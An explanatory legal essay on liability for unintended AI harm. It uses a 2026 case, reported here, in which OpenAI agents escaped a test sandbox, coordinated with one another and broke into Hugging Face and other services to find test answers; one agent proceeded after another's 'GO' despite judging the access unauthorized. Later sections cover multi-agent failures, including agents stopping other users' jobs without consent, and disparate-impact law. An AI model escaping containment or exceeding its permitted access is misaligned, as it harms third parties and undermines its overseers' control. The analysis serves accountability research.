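# Accountability for AI harms that no one intended or designed

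## How law assigns responsibility, and where unintended AI harm falls outside it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, a court or regulator has to decide which person or company is responsible. Most of the law on this question developed around people who acted intentionally or carelessly. AI systems can cause harm that nobody intended or designed, and several systems can cause a harm together. Some legal rules already assign responsibility without proof of intent. They cover practices that disadvantage one group more than another, dangerous activities, defective products, markets that work badly although no firm broke the law, and firms whose failure could cause widespread damage. Some funds also pay victims without a finding of fault. Legislatures and judges made most of these rules to address other problems, and lawyers disagree about how well they fit AI.

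A July 2026 break-in is a good first case because the main parties agree on most of the facts and nobody seriously argues that a person planned it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, often through other software. OpenAI meant to keep them in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, but they escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software inside it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on test problems then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. On July 9, one took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. By July 11, agents were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share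 AI models and datasets. The attack ended on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company later said that five customer datasets were involved, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI added that some of its agents had copied private test material into a public dataset. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

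The incident also involved other firms. JFrog made Artifactory, the flawed software in the sandbox. Modal's own infrastructure was not breached, but its customer had left an entry point unsecured. In a statement updated through late July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had entered four accounts during the incident, each on a different outside service. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

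When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, it did not know whose agents had carried it out. By OpenAI's account, a security alert on July 19 started an investigation, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company announced its involvement on July 21, a week after the attack ended. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. This conflict matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but it matters less because OpenAI concedes that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

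### Intent, carelessness and proof

In law, someone intends a result if they act in order to bring it about or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Intent doesn't require malice. Someone who breaks into a computer only to look up a quiz answer still intends the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent," but that doesn't quite settle the legal question. The instructions the models received come closer to settling it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were told to hack the test's targets, but nobody told them to attack another company.

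Recklessness and negligence are weaker kinds of fault than intent. A reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care, whether or not they thought of the risk. OpenAI has published much of the evidence a negligence claimant would want. It ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products and without its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that unsolved group. In OpenAI's defense, it had tested the sandbox, no one knew about the flaws, and a test of hacking ability with the anti-hacking safeguards switched on would measure very little.

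Whether this was also recklessness depends on who knew what. OpenAI reports that the significance of the May observations was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5. That could be most of the defense against a charge of recklessness, but it is a poor excuse in a negligence case because a careful company passes warnings up to its leaders.

A claimant must also prove causation. The usual starting point is the but-for cause, one without which the harm would not have happened. OpenAI's review is directly relevant here because it found that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But that monitoring includes improvements OpenAI made using what it learned from the incident. A defense lawyer would ask whether the monitor available in early July would have caught the same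 activity, and the published finding doesn't show whether it would have.

The last element is the standard of proof, meaning how sure the court must be. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence leaves a judge 70% sure that a company was at fault, a claimant can therefore win damages even though a prosecution would fail.

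### Why hacking laws fit badly

Computer-crime statutes mostly require a mental state that is hard to find when no one intended the harm. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which requires intent to secure unauthorized access. No one at OpenAI appears to have had that intent. The firm sees a possible gap in the statute for those who negligently or recklessly release a system able to do such damage. The American federal equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would probably cover the same acts by a human hacker, but its application is uncertain when no individual directed them.

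California's version applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. On September 29, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under that statute. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes two ways the group's lawyers could meet the "knowingly" requirement. They could argue that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face, or that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness." The second argument is the conventional one, but it looks hard to prove on the public evidence. Staff knew that agents had got onto the internet before, which is well short of knowing that they would break into a third party's systems.

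Another weakness of the case is that the group was not the one hacked. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group's claimed injury is dozens of staff hours diverted to briefing people about the incident, and that the group wants court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." Hugging Face had not sued. Delangue instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A rule that relies on the victim to sue goes unenforced when the victim prefers to negotiate.

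On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares, and unfair competition, which includes misleading the public about safety. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models, and alleges that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.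 That may be true, but it is a weak answer to a charge of foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab had identified.

The newer AI laws did not cover the event either. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but, according to KQED, only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the policy researchers Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien judge that the event probably fell below the thresholds in Illinois and New York as well. Much of the early public record therefore came from what the two companies chose to publish.

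### Three kinds of unintended harm

The simplest kind of unintended AI harm comes from the failure of one system. If a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose and a patient falls ill, investigators have one event, one product and one victim to examine. Existing law handles this kind of harm better than any other kind AI causes, even if the software is hard to inspect.

Pattern harm is visible only across many decisions. A hiring program might select women at a lower rate than equally qualified men, yet each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which may look defensible. The harm is in the difference between the rates, which only someone with the records of many applicants can calculate. Examining the intent behind a single decision won't reveal it.

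In interaction harm, several AI systems together produce a result that none would have produced alone. The Hugging Face attack involved a good deal of this. The agents were working on separate tasks and OpenAI had not connected them, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to share discoveries and divide the work. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that this would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Some agents refused to take part at all. It is hard to identify any single agent without which the break-in would not have happened, so the but-for test helps little when applied to individual agents. It does work when applied to OpenAI, because all the agents were OpenAI's. If the agent that hesitated had belonged to one company and the agent that posted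 "GO" to another, a claimant would have struggled to say whom to sue.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Philosophers identified versions of these difficulties well before AI agents existed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can still predict its behavior. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of their acts.

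Sven Nyholm replied in 2018, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, that this treats the machine as more independent than it is. Automated cars and weapons act in collaboration with people who set the goal, supervise, and can stop or alter the machine, so responsibility stays with the people who supervise it. Nyholm's reply fits the Hugging Face case well, because OpenAI chose the goal, removed the safeguards and could have ended the runs. But his argument depends on people actually supervising the system, and it weakens as systems run longer with fewer people watching.

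In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands. Anyone looking for the responsible individual at OpenAI would soon face the same problem, because one team saw the warning signs in May, other people ran the July response, and still others designed the tests or decided where the monitors would run. Each might have acted reasonably on what they knew.

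Helen Nissenbaum addressed the problem of assigning responsibility for harm caused by software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Part of her answer was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm however careful it was. Victims can then be compensated without having to work out who inside the company did what, and the company has a reason to find its own weak points. Strict liability adds nothing to Thompson's treatment of individuals' moral responsibility, and it works only if the victim can identify the company.

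### Rules against blaming the machine

Nissenbaum also warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. California has prohibited a version of this since January 1, 2026, when AB 316 took effect as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The rule applies to both the developer, which builds a model or system, and the deployer, which puts it to use.

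AB 316 removes one defense and creates no new liability. The claimant must still prove every element of a claim under some other law, and the defendant may still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault belongs to others. In the nonprofit's suit, the law prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted on their own, but it does not establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly."

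English law has reached a similar position without a statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement in 2026 on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The statement doesn't bind courts, though lawyers expect it to influence them. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the central passage: a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable." The panel reasons that an AI is not a legal person, so the inquiry always goes back to human decisions about testing, supervision and use. It also thinks that more autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. Developers get more protection where a bad actor misuses a general-purpose system, and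 a victim who was partly at fault may recover less.

Both rules still require foreseeability, so Matthias's gap survives in law where an AI's act is of a truly unforeseeable kind. The resulting harm may go uncompensated under ordinary negligence. The words "of the kind" narrow the gap considerably, because a court need only ask whether OpenAI could have predicted that agents would leave the sandbox and enter other people's systems, not whether it could have predicted this particular attack. Mishcon de Reya says the next company in this position will find it harder to plead ignorance. Some scholars would close the gap altogether by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting.

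### Could courts impute intent instead?

Gervais and Nay make a serious case in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can keep using intent when it deals with these harms. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of someone's mental state. Courts routinely infer it from conduct or attribute it to someone who lacked it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who said he had sold his farm as a joke had to honor the contract, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a real sale. Corporations have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. American statutes recognize contracts that software makes with no human watching, and the necessary intent comes from the decision to deploy the software. On this view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose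 and attribute it to the company behind the system, without deciding whether the system has a mind or making it a legal person.

Gervais and Nay support the argument with two experiments on AI agents. One tests whether the agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures, and the other tests whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Under a related proposal, "operational agency," courts would likewise treat a system's observable behavior, such as how it pursues goals, as evidence in tracing fault to the people and companies behind it.

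In the Hugging Face records, one agent described the operation in its written reasoning as an attack on a third party and "arguably unauthorized." If a court accepted that text as evidence of knowledge and attributed the knowledge to OpenAI, the first route in the nonprofit's suit would become available.

The decision to deploy the agents shows an intent to attack the test's targets, but whether that intent extends to Hugging Face is in dispute. Extending it is also dangerous in criminal law. Gervais and Nay themselves worry about reducing culpability to strict liability, which would allow a company to be convicted of an intentional crime when it was at most careless.

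The larger limit of imputed intent is that it works best on a single goal-seeking agent that leaves a readable record. A hiring program that selects too few women may have no purpose regarding women that anyone could infer, and in an interaction harm every system involved may have been pursuing an ordinary goal. Gervais and Nay acknowledge a second strategy, taken from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, which holds the responsible people to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness, and disregards the machine's intentions. That looks like the better starting point for pattern and interaction harms, along with rules that require neither intent nor fault.

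Anyone comparing such rules needs the answers to five questions:

- What triggers the rule: an injury, an unequal result, a defect, or just the size of a firm?
- Who is the defendant, and can a victim identify that company from the outside?
- What must the claimant or regulator prove, and to what standard?
- What remedy follows: money, a court order, a change to the market, or a duty to report?
- Where does the rule fail, either because it misses a kind of harm or because nobody able to use it has a reason to?

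## How separate AI systems cause harm together

Interaction harm takes several forms, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures by what the systems are trying to achieve. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders don't want, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. The paper also lists seven risk factors: private information, network effects, selection for bad traits, unstable dynamics, problems of trust and commitment, abilities or goals that appear only in groups, and security weaknesses between agents.

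A court will usually care more about how the harm came about than about the systems' goals. The four most important mechanisms are shared errors, feedback loops, overuse of shared resources, and delegation chains in which no agent checks the whole task.

### Shared errors

Suppose five employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. If they all use one tool with the same cutoff, all five reject the same 40% of applicants. An audit of any one employer would show the same rejection rate in both cases. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and it can cause harm even if the tools never interact.

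*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model then recommends for or against them. On average the models advised against 41.8% of applications, close to the figure in the example. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Independent decisions at the average rate would produce about 3%, though this comparison is rough because rates varied between positions. Of people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

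These rates are well below 40% because most employers did not share a model. But the vendor reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same results.

Some of the overlap could be deserved, since a weak applicant might fail everywhere on the merits, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality. They compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections looked independent. That comparison is weak evidence because the experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for every employer to reject. The vendor's simulation is stronger evidence. It ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful passed 52 of them. Nearly every applicant could therefore pass somewhere,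 but people who apply to a handful of similar jobs never find the models that would have passed them.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics of algorithmic monoculture have overstated its harm. If 100 people apply for 60 jobs, 40 end up without one however the employers choose, so a shared ranking only changes which 40. Once the first employer has hired, its runner-up may well be the next employer's first choice. This seems right for jobs, and it makes the 40% in the example a poor estimate of lost employment. The argument doesn't apply to decisions without a fixed number of places. If five hospitals use one diagnostic model that overlooks a rare illness, no other patient gains from the missed diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because every outcome follows from one algorithm's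 ranking.

Organizations that buy AI models from different companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. The researchers also simulated a market in which 20 employers used randomly chosen language models to rank applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

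Later measurements also show that AI models' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged other models' answers, and judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Judges from Google's Gemini family had a correlation of 0.40, so using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher average error correlation in forecasting, 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, although one of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old.

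A correlation of 0.42 would change the hiring example considerably. For example, if the five tools shared one decision on each of 42% of applicants and judged the rest independently, their decisions would have that correlation and all five would reject about 17% of applicants. This figure is only illustrative, because benchmark errors are not hiring decisions and other patterns with the same correlation would give different totals.

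Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. That is a small number of problems, and some may simply be very hard. Still, an expert witness who compared AI tools two at a time could badly understate how often every tool on the market fails the same person.

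### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, each system reacts to what the others have just done, so a small disturbance can grow even when every system follows its instructions. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when, according to Hammond and colleagues, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents.

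Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, an investment fund's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It could not distinguish new buyers from traders reselling the same contracts. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

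The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But the disturbance had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading, which left so few serious offers that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

The explanation of the crash has since changed. The regulators' report focused on the fund's selling program and high-frequency traders' response to it. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that prices are about to fall. He pleaded guilty the next year. Later studies, as Hammond and colleagues summarize them, concluded that high-frequency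 algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances.

An investor who sold at the bottom could prove exactly how much they lost. The obvious defendant would have been the fund in 2010 and Sarao in 2015. Sarao's conduct was deliberate and illegal, but his orders could move prices only if other traders reacted to them. Investigators had unusually complete trading records and still disagreed about the cause after years of work, so the but-for test gives no clear answer for either defendant.

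### Overuse of shared resources

AI systems that share a fishery, a computing budget or a clinic's calendar can each make a reasonable claim on it and still leave the group worse off. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, an experiment in which language models from 2024 shared a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models have similar trouble.

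Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five recent models in 77 scenarios. Each scenario involved several people with different requests and one shared resource. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. A third version removed the messaging. The settings were a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings made by personal assistants. The results for two Claude models in the first three settings, as percentages of the best achievable result, were:

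| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal-assistant setting, the coordinator honored a user's specific request about twice as often as separate agents did. Without messaging, teams sharing the computing budget fell to 7% and 2%. But in the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without messaging, probably because they could still read shared patient notes.

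The causes differed by setting. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, which would complicate a lawsuit, because the user whose job was stopped has a complaint even though the group is better off. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents failed to book some urgent patients whose details had arrived over several calls. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run.

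Several of the failures had simple fixes. The researchers reran failed personal-assistant cases with a check that blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. A platform operator can install such a check, but an individual user can't, so the operator is a plausible defendant even if it built none of the agents. The scenarios were simulations, and Claude models labeled consent without their labels being validated against human judgments, but the group results came directly from the logs.

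Agents can also waste a resource by avoiding it together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning kept AI agents off the emptier of two roads. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The researchers attribute this to the combination of similar models and identical information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates that combination more cleanly. Groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's instructions included a random number. Groups wasted more capacity when all their members received the same number than when they received different ones. For two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, so a test of any one agent would have missed the problem.

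### Delegation chains in which no agent checks the whole

Organizations often divide a large task among agents, and small errors can build up as work passes from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less, but a chain of agents can fail even if each one does its part well.

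*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of this. The researchers asked Claude models to build a tool that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent split the task into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No tool could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

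Teams of agents generally gave up more than single agents did. In the sepsis task, tools built by teams of the most capable model, Mythos Preview, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than tools it built alone, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients among the 28 with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent alone, or by testing the team on a different task.

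The researchers attribute the gap in the sepsis task mostly to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete tool on real data, less likely to notice harm, and less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. Accounting for those three behaviors removed 84% of the gap, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant. In the recommender task, the same explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

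Group chat and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole tool and could change any file. In a negligence case, a deployer that could have added this role will find it hard to argue that nothing could have prevented the harm. However, all the models were Claude models, and the researchers built the conflict between safety and cost into the tasks.

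The remedy also assumes that someone can appoint the safety lead. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organization governs every agent, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company that controls every agent can appoint a safety lead itself. Companies working under agreed rules would have to negotiate one, and on public infrastructure nobody has the authority to appoint one. Even finding out who delegated what to whom may depend on records that no single company holds.

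### What the claimant is left with

In an ordinary product case, the claimant points to the part that failed. But after the Flash Crash, an engineer could have examined the fund's selling program and found that it worked as designed. In the experiment with nine agents, the fault was that the agents all had the same instructions, which is a property of the group. The sepsis tool is an easier case, even if none of the eight coders made an obvious mistake, because the finished product performed badly and one company would have sold it.

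Finding the decision-maker can be just as hard. Hammond and colleagues separate the question of who answers for one agent's act from the question of how to divide responsibility when several agents contributed. They think joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any responsible party, could help divide responsibility once a court knows who answers for each agent. Such liability would not help a rejected applicant much if all five employers chose a respectable tool with an ordinary rejection rate, because a court might find that none of them did anything wrong.

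The claimant may not even be able to show a loss. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the five employers. With one shared tool, all five employers reject the same 400 people, whereas with independent tools all five would have rejected only about 10. Each of the 400 can argue that at least one independent tool would almost certainly have let her through. But she can't show that she would have got a job, and if the number of jobs is fixed, someone else would have missed out if she had. The users who shared a computing budget are in a similar position. With Opus 5, separate agents achieved less than half of what one coordinator did, but no user can say how much of the missing value was theirs without settling how the coordinator would have divided the budget.

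## Disparate impact: liability for unequal results

An applicant who can't show that anyone meant to exclude her may still have a claim in the United States. Disparate impact law prohibits a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever its purpose. Judges developed it for diploma requirements and written tests. It is fairly well suited to software that ranks people, because claimants can compare selection rates instead of looking for a motive inside a model. But the federal government has been withdrawing from enforcement since April 2025, leaving most of that work to private claimants and the states.

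### The three-step test

The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation."

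The fullest recent account of what came next is by an opponent of the doctrine, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). In 1989, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery called *Wards Cove*, the Court held that claimants can't rely on a racial imbalance alone. They must identify the particular practice that caused it. The Court also left claimants with the burden of persuading a judge that the employer's business justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that second holding in 1991 and wrote the test into Title VII:

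1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so it is lawful only if the work requires that ability. Even then, a claimant could propose a less exclusionary alternative, such as a hoist.

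Each side has to prove its part to the ordinary civil standard. A winning claimant can receive back pay and an order to stop the practice. Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for distress only for intentional discrimination.

In 2015 the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing in *Inclusive Communities*. A Texas nonprofit had argued that the state gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods and too few in white ones. The Court allowed such claims only if the claimant could show "robust causality," meaning a connection between the disparity and the defendant's own policy. When the case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit failed to show that connection and lost.

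Software makes causation easier to prove in one respect. An expert with access to a hiring model can rerun the same applicants with a feature removed or the cutoff changed, which nobody can do with a committee. The obstacles are getting access and separating the model's effect from the decisions of the people who use its scores. If recruiters see a score but decide for themselves, the employer can blame the disparity on them. Title VII helps a little by letting a claimant challenge a whole decision process when its elements can't be separated for analysis.

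### How large a gap is enough?

Title VII sets no threshold for how large a disparity must be. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines that include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a group has probably suffered an adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 60% of men and 50% of women, the women's rate is about 83% of the men's, so the employer passes.

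Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference varies from sample to sample. With 100 men and 100 women, the overall selection rate is 55% and the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.070. The difference of 0.10 is 1.42 standard errors. Courts usually want about two, which corresponds to a gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With the same rates and more applicants, the answer changes:

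| Applicants in each group | Selected | Ratio | Standard errors | Chance of so large a gap if both groups had the same underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 men, 50 women | 0.83 | 1.42 | about 16% |
| 200 | 120 men, 100 women | 0.83 | 2.01 | about 4% |
| 1,000 | 600 men, 500 women | 0.83 | 4.49 | less than 0.001% |

The employer with 1,000 applicants in each group passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test badly. A small employer can have the opposite result. If it hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of 0.6 fails the four-fifths rule, but choosing the eight hires at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time.

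The four-fifths rule can also mislead when pass rates are very high or very low. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although the second group is rejected five times as often. Significance testing, by contrast, can flag very small gaps when an AI tool screens many people. With a million applicants in each group, a gap between 50% and 49.8% is statistically significant, but few people would call it discrimination. A judge assessing a large vendor's tool needs both the ratio and the significance test, as well as evidence of how much a rejection harms the applicant.

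The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, calls the four-fifths rule "suspect" in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. That is a reasonable criticism of a rule of thumb. But the agency puts Fisher's exact test on the same list, even though it is the standard calculation for the employer with twenty applicants.

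Its complaint about missing data is stronger. Lenders and employers often don't know an applicant's race, so experts infer it from surname and address. The FTC points to critics who find that this method has high error rates for racial minorities. A claimant without group data has to use an estimate like this or abandon the claim at the first step.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Before machine learning, a claimant at the third step had to think of another test and show that it worked. When the test is a model, a computer can do much of the search for an alternative. Many different models can predict about equally well from the same data, and their disparities may differ.

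A developer sets aside some past cases for testing and trains many versions of the model on the rest, changing which information each version uses or how heavily it weighs that information. Another method is to add a penalty to the training objective, so that training minimizes prediction error plus some multiple of the gap between groups. Raising the multiple shrinks the gap and usually, at some point, reduces accuracy. The developer then compares every version's accuracy and selection-rate ratio on the test cases. This comparison requires knowing each person's group, but the finished model doesn't use that information.

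Suppose a lender's current model correctly classifies 82.0% of past applicants and has a ratio of 0.70. The search finds one version with 81.9% accuracy and a ratio of 0.79, and another with 80.0% accuracy and a ratio of 0.90. Across 100,000 applications, the 81.9% version would make 100 more mistakes than the current model, and the 80.0% version would make 2,000 more. There is a real dispute over whether a model that makes 100 extra mistakes is "equally effective". If the lender tested on 10,000 past cases, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 0.75 points, so the 0.1-point loss may not be real. Comparing the models case by case would narrow the margin but might not settle the matter.

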